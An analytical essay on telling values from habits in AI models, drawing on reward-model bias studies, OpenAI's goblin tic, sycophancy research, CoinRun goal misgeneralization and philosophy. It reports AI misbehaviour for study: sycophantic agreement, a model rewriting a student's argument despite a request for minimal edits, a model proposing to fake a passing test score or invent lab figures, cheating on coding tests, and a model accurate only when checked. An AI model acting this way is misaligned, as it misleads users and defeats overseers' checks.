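Bharadwaj and colleagues tested which features reward models favour by having a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, so a model that uses many lists may be giving people what they want. For vagueness and jargon, however, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and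 at −0.12 with people's.

A slight bias towards jargon in the training data can become a much stronger one in a reward model. When only one of two answers used jargon, the original raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, yet reward models trained on their judgements favoured jargon much more than the people in the experiment did. This amplification happened before any reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may instead have arisen because the people in the experiment were not the original raters, and because jargon is easier to notice when two answers are otherwise almost identical.

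*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases in all five of the reward models it tested, including one at the top of a public leaderboard. One was a bias against expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also preferred wrong answers stated without a hedge to the same answers with one. A language model trained on such scores would sound confident on every subject, and a tester might mistake this for boldness.

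Attempts to remove one bias can introduce another. An older reward model in the study favoured long answers. Developers chose the newer models' training data to prevent this, but several of these models penalised length so much that they sometimes picked a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases by editing the reward models' internal activity. For hedging, they averaged a model's activity over answers with a hedge and over the same answers without one, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and deleted the part of the activity along that direction. This method reduced the biases involving length and hedging, and in three models the bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with users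 who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or did some other damage. They also judged a fifth bias, towards the writing styles of particular language models, to be too entangled with content for such a simple method.

A bias that can be removed cleanly is probably a response to a simple surface feature, but a bias that resists removal may still be a habit with a complicated cue. These results describe reward models, and Fein and colleagues did not check how much of each bias a language model would pick up from training with these reward models.

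### The goblins

The process is easier to follow when the trait is clearly not a value. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures heavily in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for them. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

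With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI noticed where they were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, one of which was called "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but for 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times higher under Nerdy than elsewhere:

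(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions called for playfulness, which explains some of this, but they didn't mention goblins. OpenAI's researchers compared answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had made no difference, that figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was.

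OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. The tic was spreading, and a tester who compared only the rates with and without the instructions would miss it. Suppose there were 78 mentions per 10,000 answers with the instructions and 1 without them, and both rates then grew tenfold. The new rates would be 780 and 10, and the ratio would still be 78 to 1. Before or after the growth, the tester would conclude that the tic belonged to the Nerdy personality, and the persistence test would class it as a habit. That classification is correct, but the reasoning behind it overlooks the spread.

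In ordinary use, the growth in goblin mentions was very uneven across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. It reports a 64% rise for the default personality, while *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports a 3.2% fall. One explanation is that the tic was cued by a playful tone, which Quirky and Friendly share with Nerdy and which Professional lacks. If so, the tic had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it, but only to settings with a similar cue.

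OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when Nerdy responses were excluded from the comparison. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also identified as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

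OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the tic becomes more common in the model's output, and that output becomes training data. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct check. GPT-5.5 may have picked up the goblin tic from both the reused answers and the reward itself, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

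By the time employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it was too late to retrain the model, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes the instruction. A tester who studied Codex with the instruction in place might report that the habit had gone, but the instruction controls the behaviour, so the test would show little about what the model would do without it.

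Ryle's contrast between one response and many also applies here. A person with a good sense of humour finds different jokes for different occasions, whereas the model kept making the same joke, comparing things to small troublesome creatures and changing only the creature, for example to a raccoon or a pigeon.

### Traits that survive translation

An experiment on other traits supports the last step in OpenAI's account, in which a tic passes to a model through training data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the model Qwen on answers written by Llama and another on answers written by Gemma. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts by their source, could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. They also trained Llama and Gemma on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling those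 two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A model can evidently acquire another model's style from its text alone, without any reward for it.

These manners persist when answers are reworded and when the requests change. Given answers from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek released by early 2025, a classifier identified which model had written each one 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When another model had paraphrased the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was still right 91.4% of the time. The figure was 91.8% for answers translated into Chinese and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. With four smaller models, a classifier trained on answers to one collection of requests was right at least 88% of the time on answers to three other collections.

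A strict persistence test would therefore find many values here, but some of the features the classifier uses are clearly not values. ChatGPT often began answers with "certainly", and Claude often used "according to the text". Paraphrasing or translation can remove those phrases, so the differences that survive must lie partly in what the answers cover and how fully. The researchers had a language model describe the differences, and it described ChatGPT as more detailed and Claude as more concise. Either trait could reflect a concern for the reader, or it could be an artifact of a reward for length or of an attempt to prevent one. A trait that survives translation into Chinese doesn't depend on particular English words, but that doesn't make it a value, since a thoughtless habit of adding extra paragraphs would survive too.

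Not all of these differences come from rewards, either. Sun and colleagues could also tell apart four models that had not yet been trained as assistants, with 87.3% accuracy, so a tester who finds a persistent manner can't assume that a reward model caused it.

A persistent style is more suspect when it continues despite a request to stop. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 essays that students had written in 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes, mostly in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct the grammar changed this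 to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

An editor who cared about good argument would have noticed that the new sentence contradicts itself. The change looks more like a habit of rewriting, which the essay triggered despite the instruction. This is only one sentence, but the common direction of the changes across 86 essays is harder to explain as good editing, because a good editor asked to fix the grammar leaves the argument alone.

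### Good conduct that spreads the same way

Good conduct can spread from one setting to others just as silly or harmful traits can, so a trait's breadth is not in itself a warning sign. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to show fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated conversations in twelve domains, such as law, education and health, and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it standard.

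The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not trained it on, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The researchers then trained another model in which the 5% came only from conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, which used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

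As in the goblin case, a reward applied in one setting changed behaviour in settings where nobody had applied it. A tester who knew only that a trait had spread from health to coding, or from the Nerdy personality to others, couldn't tell whether it was more like honesty or more like goblins. Knowing the trait's origin wouldn't help either, since both traits came from a reward.

The cases differ, however, in what spread. In one published example, a student has lost the data from a lab experiment and has 45 minutes to hand in the report. The comparison model suggests including typical figures, labelled as illustrative. The model trained on all the domains tells the student not to invent numbers, and to hand in an honest but incomplete report with an offer to repeat the measurements. In another example, a user needs a program to reach a high score on a test. The comparison model proposes making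 the program return a passing score without doing any work, while the trained model proposes building something that works. Refusing to invent data and building a working program are quite different behaviours, but both could serve a concern for honest results, whereas the goblins had no such common purpose.

The researchers chose and shortened those examples, so the examples illustrate the difference but do not show how common it is. The evaluations provide broader support because they came from many sources and tested for different failures. But separate habits could still produce some of the improvement. For example, a model that had learned to add a caveat to everything might score better on both medical advice and honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing gains in factual accuracy and improvement on an evaluation that penalises unnecessary requests for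 clarification.

The researchers also tested whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. So the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from practice with difficult conversations, though the reward may have instilled a habit rather than a value.

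The models' behaviour under pressure is more informative. When the researchers told them to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by about 0.09 when told to act as a careful medical adviser, so a general habit of ignoring instructions would not explain the trained model's resistance. One would expect this selective resistance from a model concerned for the patient, but a learned response to prompts that sound malicious might also explain it.

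The trained model also held up better than a model without any reinforcement learning when the researchers went on to train it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened almost as much as the other model's, but it changed much less outside medicine. Its score on one general set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. Because the other model had no reinforcement learning, the researchers can't say whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference. In any case, durability is weak evidence of a value, as with the diets of Atkin's migrants.

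### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with users or flattering them ahead of accuracy, is harder to classify than goblins or honesty. It is widespread and well documented. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage going along with a user's mistakes. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to going along. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more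 answers increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the rest, as their theory predicts.

The bias is towards agreement rather than any particular opinion. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can favour agreement both with a user who calls climate change a hoax and with one who says the opposite. So a sycophantic model says opposite things to different people, rather than repeating one response as with the goblins. Both statements may serve the aim of pleasing the user, so by Ryle's standard sycophancy looks more like an aim than a tic.

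*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes treating sycophancy as a strategy, and cites a finding that models endorse either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they hear. A model that had learned a much simpler rule, to find the opinion in a request and restate it, would also say opposite things to different people.

Fein and colleagues provide some evidence about how mechanical the preference for agreement is, though again only in reward models. They used questions that each reward model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion. The oldest model favoured the user's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong and 60% when it was right, so correctness seemed to make no difference. One of the newer models favoured the user's answer 24% of the time when it was wrong and 96% when it was right, so the user's opinion still had some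 influence, but correctness usually outweighed it.

Sycophancy may also not be an artifact, because people may want it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers about half the time, while language-model judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaced human raters with those judges would probably get more flattery than people had asked for. Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters might reward agreement with a mistake because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because they share the mistake and think the answer is right. The second reason leads them to predict more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

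An experimenter could tell whether a model echoes users' opinions or aims to please them by testing it on users who would be annoyed by agreement. Suppose a woman shares the first chapter of her novel and says that she thinks it is excellent, but that she stopped speaking to her last three readers because they praised everything. A model that echoes opinions would call the chapter excellent. A model that aimed to please her would find some faults, and fewer if she then seemed hurt. A model that cared about the novel would mention the faults however she reacted. If a model adjusted its criticism to her mood, and found new ways to please her when the old ones failed, its sycophancy would meet much of the definition of a value, even though nobody had meant to train the model to have it.

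## How the description of a preference decides whether it persists

Two testers with the same transcripts of a sycophantic model can disagree about whether its preference persists only because they describe its behaviour differently. A tester who describes the preference as an opinion about climate change will find that it disappears when the user changes, while one who describes it as a preference for agreeing with the user will find that it persists.

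### One man and four mistakes

An accountant notices four mistakes in one week. At a budget meeting, a colleague's slide has the wrong total, and he says so in front of everyone. At a family dinner, his father-in-law puts a story in the wrong year, and he says nothing. At a party, a friend misreads the dose on a bottle of cough medicine, and he takes her aside to tell her. At his daughter's school play, the narrator skips a line, and he keeps quiet.

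| Setting | What he does | "Corrects people in public" | "Corrects a mistake if someone is about to act on it" | "Does what is best for the people around him" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget meeting | Speaks up | Yes | Someone is, and he does | Yes |
| Family dinner | Says nothing | No | Nobody is, and he doesn't | Yes |
| Party | Takes his friend aside | No | Someone is, and he does | Yes |
| School play | Says nothing | No | Nobody is, and he doesn't | Yes |
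| Result | | Vanishes | Conditional | Persists |

If his preference is for correcting people in public, it disappears after the meeting, so under the persistence test it is a habit. If it is for doing what is best for the people around him, it persists and is a value. The conditional description fits neither category, because a tester could say that the preference persists, since he follows the same rule all four times, or that it doesn't, since he corrects only two of the four mistakes.

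A tester can describe any agent's choices so that a preference persists across settings, or so that it appears in the first setting and vanishes in the rest. Suppose an agent has two options in each of four settings, and a description marks one option in each setting as the one that fits. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible descriptions. Whatever the agent chooses, one of them fits all four choices, and another fits only the first. If English has no short phrase for a description, the tester can spell it out setting by setting, as in "speaks up at meetings, keeps quiet at dinners".

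Most of the sixteen would sound contrived, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Philosophers have had the same difficulty in at least three other subjects.

### Emeralds, a maple tree and a trip to Rome

Nelson Goodman found the difficulty in ordinary reasoning from past cases to new ones. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue" for objects that are either observed before some future date t and green, or not observed before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

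Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words a person learned first, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a neutral reason to reject it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would need the date to define "green", which for them means grue if someone observes it before t, and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that people should rely on words like "green" that they have often used successfully for such predictions. This is sensible advice about emeralds, but it is less reassuring about a rat or a language model, which may not sort the world the way English speakers do.

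Preferences like this are also easier to believe in than grue emeralds, because some employees do behave differently when someone is checking their work. A developer who tests whether a model falsifies accounts might describe the model as preferring accurate figures, or as preferring accurate figures when someone is checking and flattering ones otherwise. Every account the developer checks could fit both descriptions.

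In the theory of knowledge, the difficulty affects reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Only a type of process can be reliable, and the one-time events in her eyes and brain belong to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly, although here the obstruction was glass. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

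The accountant's remark at the meeting also happened only once, so it can't persist. A type of act can, but his remark belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman insist that a reliabilist must choose the type by some principle. Otherwise the theory is like explaining every horse race by saying that the suitable type of horse won, and deciding what counts as suitable only after the race. A tester makes the same mistake if they already believe that the accountant is kind and then look for a description under which he is kind four times out of four.

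Asking which habit produced the act doesn't settle on one description, because Smith may have been exercising several habits at once: concentrating, recalling which trees grow nearby and counting the points on a leaf. Choosing the narrowest type, which includes every feature that affected the result, doesn't help either. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who identifies an elm by counting the tiny notches on a leaf, dividing by six and getting nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves that look like that, so a process described this narrowly always gives the right answer, and his belief counts as justified even though it rests on numerology. Similarly, a description of the accountant that included the exact slide, room and colleague might be true of him every time those recurred, but it would be true whether he spoke from concern or from spite.

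Conee and Feldman conclude that reliabilism looks hopeless. Testers are in a better position, because they need only a description that suits a particular decision, rather than one rule that picks the right description for every act. Conee and Feldman allow that context sometimes narrows the choice, as when a man lists three ways of starting his old car and then says that the way he has just used is reliable. If a tennis club wants to know whether the accountant would make a good treasurer, it should ask whether he points out wrong totals, and can ignore the school play.

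John Broome found a related problem in decision theory, in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument, which concerns a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

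Maurice replies that staying at home is two different outcomes. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying home instead of going to Rome would not. His ranking is then:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Redescribing the options in this way removes the circle, and some redescriptions of this kind seem fair. Mamou gives Amartya Sen's example of a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but takes the small apple when the only other choice is the big one, because it is polite to leave the big one for the host. Broome worries that if any difference is enough to justify redescribing the options, anybody can escape any charge of inconsistency, and transitivity rules out nothing.

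One of his remedies is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A tester could treat settings similarly, and allow a preference to change between them only where the difference justifies the change. That would excuse the judge who is impartial only in court, but not the man who bites his nails only on the bus. But the tester must already have a view about what is worth caring about. That is tolerable when testing judges, whose job most people understand, but a serious drawback when trying to discover whether an unfamiliar agent cares about something the tester would never have thought of.

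### Children at a summer camp

The choice of description also matters in observations of real behaviour. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) studied children at a residential summer camp, where observers watched each child for more than 150 hours over six weeks. They sorted the occasions by what had just happened to the child, rather than by activity, such as woodwork or a meal. There were five situations: another child teased them or made a friendly approach, or an adult praised, warned or punished them. For each child, they recorded how often each situation led to behaviour such as verbal aggression, and then compared one set of occasions with another.

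Many children had a recognisable pattern. One child might be unusually aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, and another might show the reverse. Averaged over all five situations, the two might have looked equally aggressive. A tester who compared the first child at woodwork and at lunch might have seen no reason for the changes in his aggression, although they depended on whether an adult had warned him. The patterns were only moderately stable on average, and some children's hardly recurred at all.

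These findings support what Krahe calls coherence, in which behaviour changes predictably with the situation. They don't show that the children valued anything. A rule such as "if an adult warns him, he shouts" has the same form as a habit, with the warning as its cue. A child who shouts at adults because he thinks their warnings are unfair would also fit the rule, but he should shout less when he accepts that a warning was deserved. The study's five situations didn't separate fair warnings from unfair ones.

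### Two goals that fit the same training

Two descriptions of a preference can also imply the same behavior throughout an AI system's training and different behavior only afterwards. The classic case is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

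A tester who only counted coins could have missed this, because the coin is often in the way of an agent that simply moves right. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a crude program that cycled through three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. An agent trained similarly to the original got it in 59.13%, which on its own could look like a preference that partly persists. The 3.63-percentage-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The follow-up also describes the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

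The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to "reach the wall" rather than "get the coin" or "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Neither "go right" nor "reach the wall" therefore described the whole system, because the first fit only the agent's moves and the second fit only its reward estimates.

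The researchers could largely prevent the problem by training on levels where the descriptions conflicted. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. The problem was harder to prevent in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger area around that corner. The agents still used the location as a guide unless the area was quite large, even though it no longer matched the cheese's exact position.

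Language models face a similar ambiguity when they infer what a user wants. If someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to practise family medicine, an assistant might conclude that the user wants clear explanations or that the user wants family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains many such cases. In each, an imaginary user always chooses an option that combines one value with a surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over an option that combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. The model must then predict which option the user would choose when the features are swapped, so that the user's usual value comes with the style the user had previously rejected.

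Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 followed the user's value only 30% of the time on average. All nine were below the 50% expected from guessing, so they mostly followed the surface feature. Showing them more of the user's earlier choices, up to 40, made almost no difference. The result varied with the value, from well below 30% for some to 51% for tradition. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning.

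The benchmark tests how models infer a user's values and does not directly measure the models' own values. Following the surface feature may not have been a mistake, because the value and the feature predicted the imaginary user's earlier choices equally well, and there was no real user whose later choices could show which was right. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to go by the value. Even when they explicitly told the models to do so, the average rose only to 33%. The models did well when told which values the options embodied, so their main difficulty may have been working out the value from the examples.

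### Choosing a description

The simplest precaution is to choose the description before looking at the new choices. Shoda, Mischel and Wright used the same five situations for every child, so they couldn't make an inconsistent child look consistent by adding a sixth. But a description chosen in advance isn't always a good one. In the CoinRun experiment, the intended goal of getting the coin was known before training, and the agent still ran to the right. A tester can also commit in advance to a description as odd as "grue".

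A better method is to write down several rival descriptions and look for a case where they give different predictions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. Suppose one observer thinks the accountant corrects any mistake someone is about to act on, and another thinks he corrects only people who can't harm him. The observers agree about the colleague and the friend, but disagree about whether he would correct a wrong figure in a speech his boss is about to give. What he does in that case is some evidence for the description that predicted it.

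Accurate prediction can't always show which description of a preference is right either. Just as no observation before t can separate green emeralds from grue ones, no account that the developer checks can separate a model that prefers accuracy from one that prefers it only when someone is checking. Making the checks harder to notice doesn't solve this, because a description that mentions checking can always be adjusted to include them. Accurate prediction also doesn't distinguish values from habits. The description "opens the drawer beside the stove when he enters his kitchen" may predict a man's behaviour almost perfectly without showing whether he cares about the matches inside.

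A tester can reduce the number of contrived descriptions by penalising complexity. One method counts the bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to state a description and list its exceptions:

total length = bits to state the description + bits to list its exceptions

Suppose an observer records 100 occasions on which the accountant noticed a mistake. "Corrects mistakes" fits 60 of them, and it takes about 93.5 bits to specify which 40 are the exceptions. "Corrects a mistake if someone is about to act on it" fits 95, and specifying the five exceptions takes about 26.2 bits. Adding the condition therefore shortens the total description if the condition takes fewer than about 67 bits to state. A list of what he did each time has no exceptions but takes 100 bits. The conditional description, including its exceptions, is shorter than the list if the description itself takes fewer than about 74 bits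 to state.

Preferring descriptions that take fewer bits rules out those that only repeat the record. But the number of bits depends on the language, and someone who grew up with the word "grue" could say that emeralds are grue as briefly as anyone else says they are green. A description that is simple for the observer may also not be simple for the agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. "Find the line" and "find the yellow thing" are about equally short in English, yet the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

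Favouring simple descriptions may also lead an observer to the wrong kind of preference. Langosco and colleagues expect trained agents to learn stand-ins for the intended goal, partly because the stand-ins often use simpler features. An observer who favours simple descriptions will describe such an agent well, but may misdescribe a person whose values have many sensible exceptions, because a crude habit that fits the person's behaviour nearly as well takes fewer words to describe.

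The last approach uses the distinctions that the agent itself draws. Mamou describes a proposal by James Dreier, who would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the sort of staying at home that he does when the alternative is Rome. Nobody could actually offer him that choice, but if he would rather stay at home, he does distinguish the two ways of staying there, and his preferences are consistent. If he had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or didn't care about it, they are inconsistent.

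Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She distinguishes between two ways of going to Rome, and Dreier's question about staying at home would not reveal this distinction. A questioner could ask about every possible pairing, but Mamou thinks it unreasonable to require people to settle so many imaginary choices to count as rational. He argues instead for a separate theory of how agents represent their options and which features are relevant to them.

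Rats can't answer such questions, and people often give reasons they thought of only afterwards. A tester can instead change one feature at a time and see whether the choice changes. This shows which distinctions affect the agent's behaviour, but a habit can also depend on a distinction, such as whether a man is in his own kitchen or his parents'. The tester can't infer from behaviour which distinctions matter to an agent without some assumption about how well it pursues what it wants.

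Even carefully chosen descriptions can imply the same behavior in every setting the tester is likely to try. The accountant may do what is best for the people around him, or he may do whatever saves him trouble. Both descriptions fit, because the wrong total would have meant extra work for him, an argument with his father-in-law would have spoiled his evening, and he would have had to drive his friend to hospital. Watching him at more meetings and parties won't help much if the kind choice is also the convenient one there. It would be more useful to see what he does when the two conflict, such as when the wrong total is his own, nobody else has noticed it, and a colleague is about to rely on it.

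## Varying costs instead of settings

If the wrong total is the accountant's own, he can still correct it, but he will look careless in front of his boss. The meeting room and colleague are the same as last week and the slide is similar; only the embarrassment of speaking up has increased. In a cost test like this one, the tester holds the setting fixed, changes what someone loses or gains by acting on a preference, and observes how their behaviour responds. The loss can be money, effort, time or embarrassment. Unlike outcome devaluation, which makes the result worthless, a cost test leaves the result as good as before but makes it harder to get.

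Varying the cost while holding the setting fixed avoids two problems with the persistence test. A woman who carries her cue on her wrist wears it both before and after the cost changes, so the tester doesn't need to find and remove it. The tester also doesn't need to observe the judge at home, and can instead look at how impartial she is in court when a ruling might lose her a promotion.

### How values and habits should respond to a price

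Suppose the punctual woman takes an express bus that gets her to work at five to nine, and the fare rises from £2 to £3, then to £5 and £10. If she values being on time, she weighs each new fare against the other things she wants. At £3 she skips the express only on the occasional morning when nobody is waiting for her, and at £5 she skips it more often, so she gradually uses it less. She also looks for a cheaper way to be punctual, such as catching the slow bus twenty minutes earlier or borrowing a bicycle. When the fare comes down, she goes back to the express because she still wants what it gave her.

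If she takes the express out of habit, she pays a £3 fare without noticing. She doesn't look for another way to arrive on time, because that isn't why she takes the express. A £10 fare may make her think about the choice, and she may then give up the express all at once. After a month on the slow bus, she has a new routine triggered by the same alarm clock, so a lower fare may not bring her back.

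Her choice of substitute also helps with the problem of description. If she switches to the early slow bus, she was probably paying for punctuality. If she switches to a taxi that is warm, quiet and usually late, she was probably paying for comfort. Before the switch, "takes the express every morning" would have described her equally well in either case.

These predictions are tendencies, since some values stay fixed however much must be given up to act on them, and some habits change as the sacrifice grows. They are still more specific than the persistence test's single prediction, and a preference can meet one and fail another.

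### A model with a taste and a repeat bonus

Economists who study repeated choices often use a model that separates a lasting taste from the effect of the last choice. For an agent choosing between A and B, a simple version is

U(A) − U(B) = a − p + b·s

Here a is the agent's lasting taste for A over B, and p is how much more A costs. The bonus b goes to whichever option the agent chose last, so s is +1 if that was A and −1 if it was B. The chance of choosing A follows the logistic curve that reward models also use:

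P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − p + b·s)))

When b isn't zero, the agent's own past choice affects its present one, apart from any lasting taste. Economists call this state dependence.

Suppose two agents have both just chosen A. One has a taste for A of 2.2 and no bonus for repeating its last choice. The other has no taste, but adds a bonus of 2.2 to whatever it chose last. With no price on A, each has a 90% chance of choosing it again, so a tester who watches them for one more round cannot tell them apart. The tester then adds a price of 4 to A for one round and removes it.

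| | Taste of 2.2, no bonus | No taste, bonus of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A before the price | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of A during the price | 14% | 14% |
| Chance of A in the next round, with the price gone | 90% | 21% |
| Chance of A in that same round if there had been no price | 90% | 82% |

The price has the same effect on both agents while it lasts. Afterwards, the agent with the taste goes straight back to A. The other agent has probably just chosen B, so its bonus now goes to B. If it kept to A despite the price (a 14% chance), it has a 90% chance of choosing A again. If it switched to B (an 86% chance), it has a 10% chance of switching back. Its overall chance of choosing A is therefore about 21%.

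So in this model yesterday's price affects today's choice only where there is state dependence. A tester can look for this effect in a record of prices and choices, without running an experiment. Most real agents presumably have both a taste and some state dependence. An agent with a taste of 1.1 and a bonus of 1.1 would also start at 90% and fall to 14%, but would recover to 56%.

The model captures only part of what people mean by a habit. Both agents respond to a small price increase, choosing A 85% of the time instead of 90% when it costs 0.5 more, whereas a woman who taps her card without looking wouldn't respond at all. The bonus also depends on only one past choice. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) calls this a limited form of habit formation, but lists many influential studies that use it. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount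 Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lets b be negative for some products, as it would be for someone who had curry yesterday and so wants something else today.

### Telling the effect of past choices from lasting differences

A tester who has no record of prices learns very little about b by checking whether people who chose A last time are more likely to choose it now. They nearly always are, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) uses urns of red and black balls to explain why this proves so little. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, notes the colour and puts it back. Drawing red stands for making a certain choice.

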